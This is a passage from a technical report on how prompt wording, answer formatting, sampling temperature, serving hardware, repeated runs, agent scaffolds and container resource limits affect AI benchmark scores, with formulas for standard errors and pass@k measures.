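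The same audit describes a benchmark whose prompt instructed models to "select the correct answers" although some questions sounded as if they had only one. Models gave a single choice on 10% to 33% of the questions that needed several, and received no credit for those answers.

Frontier models also give answers that graders can't read. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a linguistics puzzle competition, the organisers graded answers from 2026 frontier models before and after light clean-up, such as removing item labels. The clean-up raised a Claude Opus model's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and that of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 from 30.5 to 45.0. It never lowered a score, and it made no difference for models whose answers were already tidy.

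Model size alone doesn't predict how often answer extraction fails either. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often a fixed pattern-matching rule failed to find an answer in a model's reply. On MMLU, the rule failed on 22% of replies from Llama 3 3B and 0.1% from Gemma 3 27B. But on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it failed on 5% of replies from the 8B version of Apertus and 21% from the 70B version.

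The share of unreadable answers is hard to predict, so an evaluator should report it for each prompt alongside the score, as Mehta recommends.

### Synonyms and sentence structure

Rewording the questions usually has a smaller effect, and the evidence on its size is harder to interpret. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models on MMLU and two other benchmarks at temperature zero. They had a language model rewrite every question in two ways, by replacing words with synonyms and by rearranging sentences, for instance from active to passive. On MMLU, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average and rearrangement by 1.6.

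Some of the synonyms changed what a question tested. One question asks which approach expresses the psychologist Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", and another option, "Homeostatic regulation", became "Equilibrium regulation". This could be unfair to a student who knew the textbook term, because recognising it is part of what the question tests.

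The results also suggest that many questions became harder. Every model that scored above 69% on the original questions lost between 7.8 and 10.2 points, whatever its size or developer. The order of the models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98 with the original order (1 means identical).

Kostić and colleagues found that scores on MMLU fell more for larger models, with a correlation of 0.84 between model size and the drop. But the smallest model scored only 13% to begin with, so its score could not fall far. On the other two benchmarks, scores fell less for larger models.

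*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) shows a similar pattern. On one set of problems with numerical answers, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the open model GPT-OSS 20B all scored 94.0%, and after paraphrasing all three fell to between 89.1% and 89.7%. Because the three models lost nearly the same amount, it is more likely that the paraphrases spoiled about one question in twenty than that each model is fragile in its own way. On a harder set of maths problems, GPT-4o lost only 0.9 points and GPT-OSS 20B lost 3.7.

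*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) reports the opposite ranking for medical questions. Models handled synonyms well but often failed when the structure changed. The study used older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and its structural changes could include substituting similar phrases. Kostić and colleagues give much stronger evidence, but the disagreement is a reason to test both kinds of change.

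### Frontier and reasoning models

Romanou and colleagues compared two commercial models with open ones on six multiple-choice benchmarks and grouped the prompt changes into four kinds. For each kind, the table gives the drop in points from the original prompt to the worst one, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, split or merged words | Extra characters around the prompt | Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | Paraphrases |
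|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure is the worst of several, so it overstates the effect of a typical change. The typos are more relevant to users than to evaluators, who can proofread their tests. The second and fourth columns are closest to the choices an evaluator makes. In those columns, Claude Opus 4.5 lost less than two points, while GPT-5 lost almost six on paraphrases. GPT-5 ran with little reasoning, a setting many evaluators use to save money, and Romanou and colleagues treat its results as a lower bound on what it can do.

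They also found that a single kind of change altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases, so a bias from the prompt won't always cancel out under the Code of Practice's comparison rule.

Ku's results are the best evidence that sensitivity is small in models that reason at length before answering. The three prompts were a bare question, an expert persona with a prescribed method, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. On the 1,037 questions, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. For both models, a statistical test showed that any difference between prompts was smaller than two percentage points.

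Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a prompt to matter. But two small models, trained to imitate the reasoning of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, scored between 57% and 63%, and their scores also varied by no more than 1.5 points across the three prompts. So high scores can't fully explain the small variation, and reasoning before the answer may well be what reduces it. Three prompts are very few, though, and a multiple-choice letter is about the easiest answer to extract.

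An instruction to answer in JSON can still sharply lower a smaller current model's score. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested models on hard maths problems with either detailed prose instructions or equally detailed instructions to answer in JSON. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.0% with prose and 88.7% with JSON. Its smaller model Haiku 4.5 fell from 80.7% to 52.5%, and GPT-4o-mini from 53.7% to 34.3%. Haiku's score was already eight points lower with the long prose instructions than with a plain request to reason step by step.

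Capability tests provide little evidence of how much prompt wording affects the newest models' scores. *AlienBench* (2026) measures how unusual a model's creative output is, as judged by other models. It uses six wordings of the same request. Across these wordings, Claude Opus 5.5's average score ranged from 3.8 to 6.6 and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.1 to 5.1. The median correlation between model rankings under different wordings was 0.75. Each average came from only ten responses, so part of the difference is chance. It is also reasonable for a creative task to be more sensitive to wording than a chemistry question with one right answer.

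When large reasoning models are given natural prompts and their answers are readable, the measured effects are often below two points, far below the 2023 figures. But those figures come from different studies with different prompts. Where one study tested two generations of models, the newer one was not clearly better. In Kostić and colleagues' tests, synonyms lowered GPT-5-mini's score by 9.3 points and GPT-4.1-mini's by 8.3, although damaged questions would hide any improvement. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, argues that the sensitivity has changed form. Early models depended heavily on the choice and order of worked examples, while later ones react more to the requested output format, the tools available and the structure of the conversation.

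A one-point shift on law school questions doesn't show how far prompt wording and format would move scores on open-ended questions about chemical synthesis. When a test feeds into a legal decision, the evaluator therefore has to run the procedure on that test rather than rely on the figures from these studies.

### Why small changes matter to a model

Part of the explanation is that models learn from their training data which formats go with which kinds of reply, so an odd format or a conflicting instruction produces a different kind of reply. This accounts for the code-formatting marks and the copied placeholder.

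Su and colleagues looked inside the model for the reason separators affect accuracy. They had Llama 3.1 8B look up a word in a short dictionary given in the prompt, and its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. The model's attention to the correct entry, meaning the weight it gives that entry when computing its answer, was 25% higher with line breaks between entries than with spaces. A clear separator apparently helps the model tell where one example stops and the next begins.

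Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a more general account. A model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, its internal state, and transforms that state layer by layer until it can predict the next token. If h₀ and h₁ are the states for two prompts with the same meaning, a first-order approximation gives

|difference in log probability of the right answer| ≤ (size of the gradient at h₀) × (distance between h₀ and h₁).

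The gradient measures how strongly the answer reacts to a small change in the state. One image classifier moved pictures of the same kind closer together through most of its layers, while language models moved prompts with the same meaning farther apart. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between such prompts grew from near zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last ones.

The theory has gaps. The inequality sets only an upper bound on the difference, so the difference can be small even when the bound is large. The approximation holds only when the two states are close together, which they are not in the later layers. When Liu and Chu made the two states identical at one layer, the outputs became more alike, but this would almost certainly happen whatever caused the original difference. Their models had at most 4 billion parameters.

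Sadrieh instead studied what happens when a model trains on several phrasings of the same instruction. Each phrasing produces its own adjustment to every parameter. For 57% of the parameters, at least two phrasings produced adjustments in opposite directions, and averaging them shrank the adjustment by about a fifth. The model therefore learns less than it could about what the phrasings have in common.

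### Remedies

Sadrieh's two methods for resolving those conflicts before each training step nearly halved the variance per example in fully retrained models, with little loss of accuracy. Training on more phrasings alone raised accuracy but did not reliably make answers more consistent.

Su and colleagues tried the simpler kind of training, with randomly chosen separators, and reported no gain in robustness. But their test could hardly have shown one, because the 3B model they retrained in the ordinary way for comparison already varied by only about one point on MMLU across the 30 separators.

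Their other remedy was to tell the model in the prompt which character separates the examples. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's average on the common-sense questions from 29.9% to 57.8%. It did less for consistency. On MMLU, the 8B model's range fell only from 18.3 to 17.5 points and the 70B version's rose slightly, but Qwen's fell from 23.5 to 15.7.

Evaluators can change the test more easily than the model. An outside evaluator can't retrain the model, and a developer would not normally do so just to steady a score. Many companies that sell access to models offer a mode that forces the output into valid JSON, which removes most unreadable answers. Where the grader compares the probabilities that a model gives to each answer option, it can use several paraphrases of each option and keep the best. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) used this method, which raised the probabilities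 of right and wrong options by similar amounts and so did not favour wrong answers.

Evaluators can also ask the model each question in several phrasings and take the majority answer. This reduces the effect of any one phrasing, but it multiplies the number of model runs and, like pass@3, changes what the test measures.

Even with these remedies, evaluators need to report how the score varies. To describe typical performance, they can report the average score over the prompts and include the standard deviation of those scores in the margin of error.

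### Choosing the best prompt

An evaluator who wants the best performance a model can reach, as the Code of Practice requires, will pick the prompt with the highest score. Suppose the model's true score is 60% with each of ten prompts, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The highest of the ten measured scores will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the true score, or about 65.4%. The extra 5.4 points are due entirely to chance.

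The errors are rarely fully independent, because all ten prompts usually run on the same 200 questions, which may happen to be easy or hard for the model. For Model A, the excess would be only about three points, about the same as for the highest-scoring of ten runs of one prompt. The excess grows slowly with the number of prompts and shrinks as the number of questions increases. With errors of 3.5 points, trying 100 prompts would produce an excess of about 8.8 points.

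The lowest-scoring of ten equally good prompts understates the score by the same 5.4 points, and a company that benefits from a low score could find reasons to prefer that prompt.

Some prompts usually are better than others, so the top scorer's lead comes partly from a real difference and partly from chance. Suppose the true scores of ten prompts average 60% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and chance adds errors with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. On average, the top scorer will measure about 65.8%, but its true score will be about 63.7%. The highest true score among the ten will average about 64.6%, and it may belong to a different prompt.

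Scoring the winner on a second set of items, the remedy mentioned in the previous section, removes the luck from the first set, so the new score estimates 63.7% without bias. That is still about a point below what the best of the ten prompts could achieve, and further below what someone might get with a prompt the evaluator never tried. The first set shouldn't be too small, because noise in it can hide the better prompts. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) studies this problem.

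If the evaluator chooses a prompt using 100 of the 200 chemistry questions and scores it on the other 100, the standard error of the final score rises from about 3.5 points to 4.9. Swapping the two halves and averaging the results recovers most of the lost precision, because every question then counts once towards the final score. The evaluator may choose a different prompt on each half, in which case the average describes the method of choosing a prompt rather than any single prompt. If similar questions exist outside the test, it is simpler to choose the prompt on those and keep all 200 for the score.

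## Repeating question-and-answer tests: temperature, random seeds and serving hardware

If an evaluator sends the same questions to the same model twice, the scores usually differ. Part of the difference comes from randomness that the software deliberately adds when it picks each token. The rest comes from rounding in the hardware and changes in the service that runs the model.

### How the software picks each token

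At each step, the model computes a number called a logit for every token it could write next. The software turns the logits into probabilities with the formula

probability of token i = exp(yᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ / T),

where yᵢ is the token's logit and T is the temperature. Suppose that on the salt question only two tokens are in contention, one leading to the right answer with a logit of 2 and one leading to a wrong answer with a logit of 1. The right token has a probability of 73% at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the token with the highest logit, which researchers call greedy decoding.

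At any other temperature, the software draws each token using a pseudo-random number generator, which produces a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers from a starting value called the seed. With the same seed and exactly the same probabilities, the software picks the same tokens again. Fixing the seed therefore repeats the first run's random choices but doesn't bring the score closer to the true score. To measure how much the score varies by chance, the evaluator has to change the seed between runs.

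Moderate temperatures seem to have little effect on average scores. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) found no significant difference between temperatures 0 and 1 on multiple-choice questions, though models struggled with maths and programming at 1.5. But the effect on a single item can be large. A model that solves an item in 40% of attempts at temperature 1 may fail it every time at temperature 0.

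Evaluators can't always choose the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 does not let users set it. In that study, three runs of GPT-5 on the same task each had a success rate close to 96%.

### Why temperature zero does not give identical answers

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1230 + 4 rounds back to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1230 + 8 rounds to 1240. Most models run in a 16-bit format such as BF16, which keeps far fewer digits than the 32-bit format FP32.

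These tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two answers to one question at the point where they first differed. In one, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one changed word can change the rest of a long chain of reasoning.

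Researchers disagree about why the order of addition changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the many parallel threads on a graphics processor (GPU), which may finish in a different order each time. Horace He, who works at the AI company Thinking Machines, disputes this in its post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results every time.

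His explanation is batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and the batch size affects how the software splits up the sums. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user cannot see or control. Yuan and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation, because they varied the batch size and hardware rather than repeating one unchanged set-up.

Different types of GPU also add numbers in different orders, because the manufacturer's software chooses a different calculation routine for each. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) searched for the fastest routine on each of three NVIDIA GPUs. The search selected the same routine on all three for only 3 of 9 typical matrix shapes.

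They also traced some of the divergence to the prompt rather than to arithmetic. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so a test that ran past midnight gave the model a different prompt. This alone made the outputs diverge for up to 37.6% of prompts.

### How far texts and scores move

He asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, so a grader checking the birthplace would have given every answer the same mark.

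Yuan and colleagues measured the scores of four small models at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of the 12 scores, in percentage points, for a reasoning model and an ordinary model.

| Test | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, BF16 | Same model, FP32 | Llama 3.1 8B, BF16 | Same model, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
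| AIME 2024, 30 competition maths problems | 9.15 | 0 | 1.92 | 0 |
| MATH500, 500 maths problems | 1.04 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy programming problems | 1.67 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The 9-point figure in the paper's abstract comes from a test in which each problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, the reasoning model's text diverged on 99.6% of the problems, yet its score had a standard deviation of only about one point. Most of the changed responses must have received the same mark, or the changes in marks must have cancelled out.

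Hosted models can vary more. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. On some tasks the best and worst runs were 5 to 15 points apart. Longer outputs were less stable. The researchers did not control the servers, so they could only speculate about the cause. When they ran Llama 3 8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, every run gave identical results, which fits He's explanation.

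### What exact repetition costs

He rewrote the calculation routines so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch size, and all 1,000 Feynman texts came out identical. The new routines increased the time a server needed for 1,000 short requests from 26 seconds to 55, or 42 after some improvement.

Using FP32 throughout doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues reduced memory use with LayerCast, a method that stores the model in 16 bits and converts each part to 32 bits just before using it. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, and its scores were almost as stable. Cooper and colleagues' routines run 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. They also gave identical results on three types of GPU for the matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's arithmetic, though other parts of the calculation could still differ. All of these fixes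 require control of the server, so an outside evaluator who rents access to a model cannot use them.

Making a test exactly repeatable doesn't make its score more accurate. In FP32, the DeepSeek model scored exactly 43.3% on AIME on all six A100 set-ups at temperature 0. When Yuan and colleagues ran it 64 times per set-up at temperature 0.7, it averaged 53% to 56%. The true scores at the two temperatures may differ, but the gap couldn't be seen from the identical scores at temperature 0. The researchers recommend sampling at a non-zero temperature, running the test several times, and reporting the average with error bars. They recommend FP32 for anyone who can do only a single run at temperature 0.

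### The same model from different providers

Anyone can download the parameters of an open model, so many companies sell access to the same one. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied such services in late 2025 and found that 23 of 29 providers offered DeepSeek-V3.1. Services for the same model differed in speed, in the longest text they accepted and in how they reported errors. Some returned empty error messages or did not support certain settings. If the evaluator's software counts an empty reply as a wrong answer, a fault in the service lowers the capability score.

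*Model Equality Testing* (2024) measured whether the answers were equally good, which Li and colleagues did not. It compared outputs from 31 services run by nine providers with outputs from the original parameters of four open models. Some services differed more from the original than a different model would have. The further apart two services' outputs were, the more their accuracy tended to differ on HumanEval, a programming test, though the correlation was moderate. Only two of the providers had disclosed optimisations that change a model's output, including quantization, which stores the parameters with fewer digits. The data are from summer 2024, and the providers may have changed their systems since.

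An outside evaluator of a closed model has no original to compare the service with, but can check for unannounced changes by asking the model a fixed set of questions at the start of the test and again at the end. If many more marks differ between these two runs than between two back-to-back runs, the service has probably changed.

### The run-to-run standard error

The size of the ordinary variation between runs follows from each item's chance of being solved. Suppose item i has a chance pᵢ of being solved on any attempt. Its mark is 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, so the mark has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If chance affects each item independently, the variances add, and dividing the total number of marks by n divides the variance by n². The score's variance is therefore

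[ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ) ] / n²,

and its square root is

run-to-run standard error = √( average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / n ).

Take a hypothetical Model C, which also averages 60% on the 200 chemistry questions.

| Chance of solving the item | Number of items | Expected marks | p(1 − p) per item | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 18 | 0.09 | 1.8 |
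| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 0.25 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 0.09 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All items | 200 | 120 | | 13.6 |

The run-to-run standard error is √13.6 / 200, or 1.8 percentage points. The usual binomial formula gives 3.5 points, because it treats every item as if it had a 60% chance. The two agree only if all items really have the same chance. In general,

average of p(1 − p) = p̄(1 − p̄) − variance of p across items,

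where p̄ is the average chance. For Model C this is 0.24 − 0.172 = 0.068. The subtracted part, divided by n, is the variance that Miller attributes to the choice of questions.

The 40 items at p = 0.5 are a fifth of the test but cause almost three quarters of the run-to-run variance. An item at 0.9 contributes about a third as much as one at 0.5, and items that the model always or never solves contribute nothing. Test scores therefore vary most between runs when the model solves many of the items about half the time.

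The true probability p that a model answers a given item correctly is unknown, but two runs are enough to estimate the variance. An item's mark changes between two runs with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single mark, so half the number of changed marks estimates the total variance. If 27 of the 200 marks change, the standard error of one run is √13.5 / 200, or about 1.8 percentage points. Averaging K runs divides the standard error by √K, so five runs would reduce Model C's to about 0.8 points.

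Since p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, the standard error can't exceed 0.5 / √n when items vary independently, which is 9.1 points for the 30 AIME problems. The standard deviation of 9.15 points in Yuan and colleagues' results would therefore mean that the model had a 50% chance of solving each problem. The standard deviation was 5.4 points across the six set-ups with one type of GPU and 11.8 across the six with the other, which shows how imprecise a standard deviation is when it comes from so few scores.

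Independence can also fail, because a busy server or a faulty connection may affect many items in the same run. The formula then gives too small an error. Comparing its result with the spread of scores from several full runs can help show whether this has happened.

### A hundred tries per question

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School (2025) repeated questions far more often than most evaluators do. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, they tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on the 198 PhD-level questions of GPQA Diamond, asking each question 100 times with each of four prompts, all at temperature 0.

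GPT-4o's overall score did not differ significantly between a prompt beginning "Please" and one beginning "I order you". But the "Please" prompt scored 61 percentage points higher on one question and 63 points lower on another. With 100 tries per prompt, the difference between two prompts has a standard error of about 7 points on a question the model answers correctly about half the time, so gaps this large are not due to chance.

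A later report from the same group gives weaker evidence for such swings. In *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested threats and offers of tips on five models, with 25 tries per question at temperature 1. Overall effects were mostly small, but scores on single GPQA questions changed by up to 36 points. With 25 tries, the standard error of a difference is about 14 points when the success rate is near 50%. Across hundreds of questions and eight altered prompts, chance alone could produce a few changes that large.

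### When a repeated item counts as passed

Pass@3 is one of several rules that turn repeated marks into a single pass or fail. If the chance of solving the item is p and there are K independent tries, the item passes with probability

- 1 − (1 − p)^K if one success is enough,
- p^K if every try must succeed.

A majority rule is in between. The table shows Model C's expected score under each rule.

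| Rule | 5 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tries | 60% | 60% |
| Any try succeeds | 73% | 80% |
| More than half succeed | 60% | 59% |
| All tries succeed | 47% | 40% |

The gaps can be even larger for real models. In Atil and colleagues' ten runs, GPT-4o solved 88% of 100 college maths questions at least once and 44% every time, and its median score was 69%.

In the first Wharton report, with the standard prompt, GPT-4o scored about 47% when more than half of the 100 tries had to be right, 36% when 90 had to be, and 30% when all had to be. The rule also changed how much the prompt mattered. Removing the instruction about answer format lowered GPT-4o's score by 8.6 points when all tries had to be right, but by only 1.5 points when more than half did.

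Someone who guesses on every try would almost never get the same four-option question right 100 times in a row, so the baseline for the strictest rule, which requires 100 correct answers out of 100, should be close to 0%. Meincke and colleagues instead used the 25% expected from guessing once per question, and concluded that GPT-4o was not significantly better than random guessing under that rule. If one correct answer is enough, a guesser would pass 76% of four-option questions with five tries and nearly all of them with 100, so that rule makes little sense for multiple-choice tests.

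The any-try rule suits tasks such as programming, where the user can check which attempt works. Requiring every try to succeed suits uses where one error does harm, but it is a poor basis for a rule about dangerous capabilities, because a model that succeeds nine times out of ten would fail most items given enough tries. Majority voting discards information, and with five tries it gives Model C's score a run-to-run standard error of 1.6 points, twice that of a simple average.

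A threshold therefore has to specify the number of tries as well as the scoring rule, and a comparison under the Code of Practice has to use the same number for both models. Suppose a provider counts a question as solved if any try succeeds, and gives the reference model 100 tries per question but the new model five. Two identical copies of Model C would then score 80% and 73%, and the one tested as the new model would look safer.

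## Repeating agent tests: runs, scaffolds and computing resources

A model working as an agent takes dozens of steps, and each step depends on what its tools returned and on the computer they run on. The tools and the computer add sources of variation to its score that a question-and-answer test does not have. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of 164 scholarly works, found that many failures that seem to come from the model start in the system around it.

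### How a small difference grows

Suppose a task takes 50 steps and any wrong step ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 60.5% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 36.4%. A one-point difference per step becomes a 24-point difference in the score. Real agents notice and undo some mistakes, so errors usually compound less than this.

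Two runs of the same agent can diverge after a single word differs. The next command may then differ, so the tool returns different text, and the model continues from that text.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, compare two runs at temperature 0 on a task from Django, a web framework. The task was to improve a class that splits long lists into pages. The two outputs were identical for 93 tokens, then differed slightly in the wording of the next sentence. One run then searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The other searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

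Repeated runs of an agent tend to diverge early. For one agent at the recommended temperature, the median pair of runs first differed at the fifth token. At temperature 0, where rounding and batching still cause differences, the median pair first differed at the 56th.

Agent runs that take different paths can still get the same score. In *CUA-Speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on a spreadsheet task that involved tidying film titles. One run took seven rounds of actions because it entered formulas row by row, and another took two because it filled the whole column at once, but all five runs got full marks. Bjarnason and colleagues expect scores to vary more as tasks get longer. This is plausible, but they used tasks from only one benchmark and did not compare short tasks with long ones.

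### Ten runs of the same agent

That benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from software projects on GitHub. The agent edits the code, and automated tests decide whether it resolved the issue (whether they decide correctly is a separate dispute). Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open models:

- Qwen3-32B, a general model
- DeepSWE-preview, the same model after further training on programming
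- Devstral-2, a larger programming model from the French company Mistral

They ran each model in two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym, at both the recommended temperature and 0. Ten runs of each of the twelve set-ups gave 60,000 attempts in total. The table gives the average score ± the standard deviation of the ten scores.

| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
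|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 23.9% ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4% ± 1.2 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 34.9% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8% ± 1.6 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Within each set-up, the best of the ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 points above the worst. That is roughly what the standard deviations imply, since the range of ten normally distributed scores averages about three standard deviations. The paper's abstract reports standard deviations above 1.5 points "even at temperature 0", which is true of three of the six set-ups at that temperature, while the other three are between 1.0 and 1.5.

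Temperature 0 never made the scores steadier, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other. An evaluator who chose temperature 0 to make the test repeatable would have badly understated what that model can do.

Developers often report improvements of two or three points from a single run. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent differ by at least two points about 35% of the time, and by at least three points about 16% of the time. To detect a true difference of Δ points between two agents, each agent needs about

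n = 2 × ( (1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ )²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With σ at 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a five-point difference takes two runs of each agent, a two-point difference takes nine, and a one-point difference takes 36. A provider who wants to show under the Code of Practice that a new model is less than two points better than its reference model would need a similar number. These runs deal only with chance on the 500 tasks and not with how the tasks were chosen.

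### Solving a task once and solving it every time

Researchers write the any-try rule from the previous section as pass@k, and the rule that every try must succeed as pass^k. An evaluator can estimate both from a larger number of runs. If the agent solved a task in c of m runs, then

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, or zero if b is larger than a. The score is the average over all tasks.

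Suppose an agent solved a task in four of ten runs, and k is five. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and six of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 6/252, or 97.6%. No choice contains five successes, so pass^5 is zero. Putting the observed 40% into the formulas from the previous section would give 92% for pass@5 and 1% for pass^5. Averaged over many sets of ten runs, the counting method gives the correct values, while putting the observed rate into the formulas makes pass@k too low and pass^k too high.

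DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, at its recommended temperature, had these results:

| Measure | Score | Tasks out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 34.4% | 172 |
| At least one success in five (pass@5) | 52.9% | about 265 |
| Five successes in five (pass^5) | 15.5% | about 78 |

So in a typical set of five attempts, the agent solves about 187 tasks at least once but not every time. Its chance of success must differ greatly between tasks, because if every task had the same 34.4% chance, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 less than 1%. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, solving 63.5% of tasks on one attempt, 76.2% at least once in five and 49.1% every time.

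In tests of dangerous capabilities, whether pass@k is the right measure also depends on the consequences of a failed attempt for the user. Someone looking for a security hole in a copy of a program on their own computer can try many times. Someone breaking into a monitored network may set off an alarm on the first failure, so the score for one attempt is more relevant in that case.

Developers report pass@k results. Simon Willison, a software developer, notes on his blog that GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of a set of reverse-engineering tasks (working out what a program does without its source code) "within four attempts". That figure is compatible with any single-attempt score between 70% and 99.2%, so a reader can't compare it directly with a threshold for single attempts.

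### Crashes and memory limits

An agent works inside a container, a sealed-off part of a computer with its own share of memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a test on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task, which Anthropic's system treated as a hard limit. It shut down any container that exceeded the limit, even for a moment. As many as 6% of tasks failed in this way, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

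The engineers then ran one Claude model with six resource settings, from the strict limit to no limit, and kept everything else the same.

| Resources allowed | Tasks lost to infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within chance variation |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

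Giving agents up to three times the recommended computing resources mainly prevents crashes. The score barely changes, because most of the agents that crashed were not on the way to a correct solution anyway. The evaluator learns nothing about the model from these crashes. Unlike ordinary random variation, their effect does not average out over more runs, because a crash can only lower a score.

Raising the resource limit beyond three times the strict limit reduced infrastructure errors by another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost four points, because agents could now use methods that need a lot of memory. This changes what the test measures. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-analysis packages. Under the strict limit, the container runs out of memory before they have written any code, while a model that programs the calculation from scratch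 can succeed. Models differ in which method they try first, so a tight limit lowers some scores more than others, and comparing two models will not cancel the effect.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. With five times the memory, scores were 1.54 points higher over 227 problems with ten attempts each.

Anthropic recommends setting two amounts of computing resources for each task, one that the container is guaranteed and a higher one at which the system shuts it down. The gap should be wide enough to prevent accidental crashes but narrow enough that scores at the two amounts differ by no more than chance would explain. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below three points unless the set-ups are documented and match.

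### Failures that are not the model's

An evaluator has to decide in advance which failures count. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, gave agents eight hours per task to make scientific programs run faster. When the infrastructure or the model provider's service failed, they discarded the run and started a new one. Wrong output, exceeding the time limit and running out of memory counted against the agent. This rule is reasonable, but Anthropic's results show that an agent can also run out of memory because the limit is too tight, so the evaluator has to check that the limit leaves room for brief peaks in memory use.

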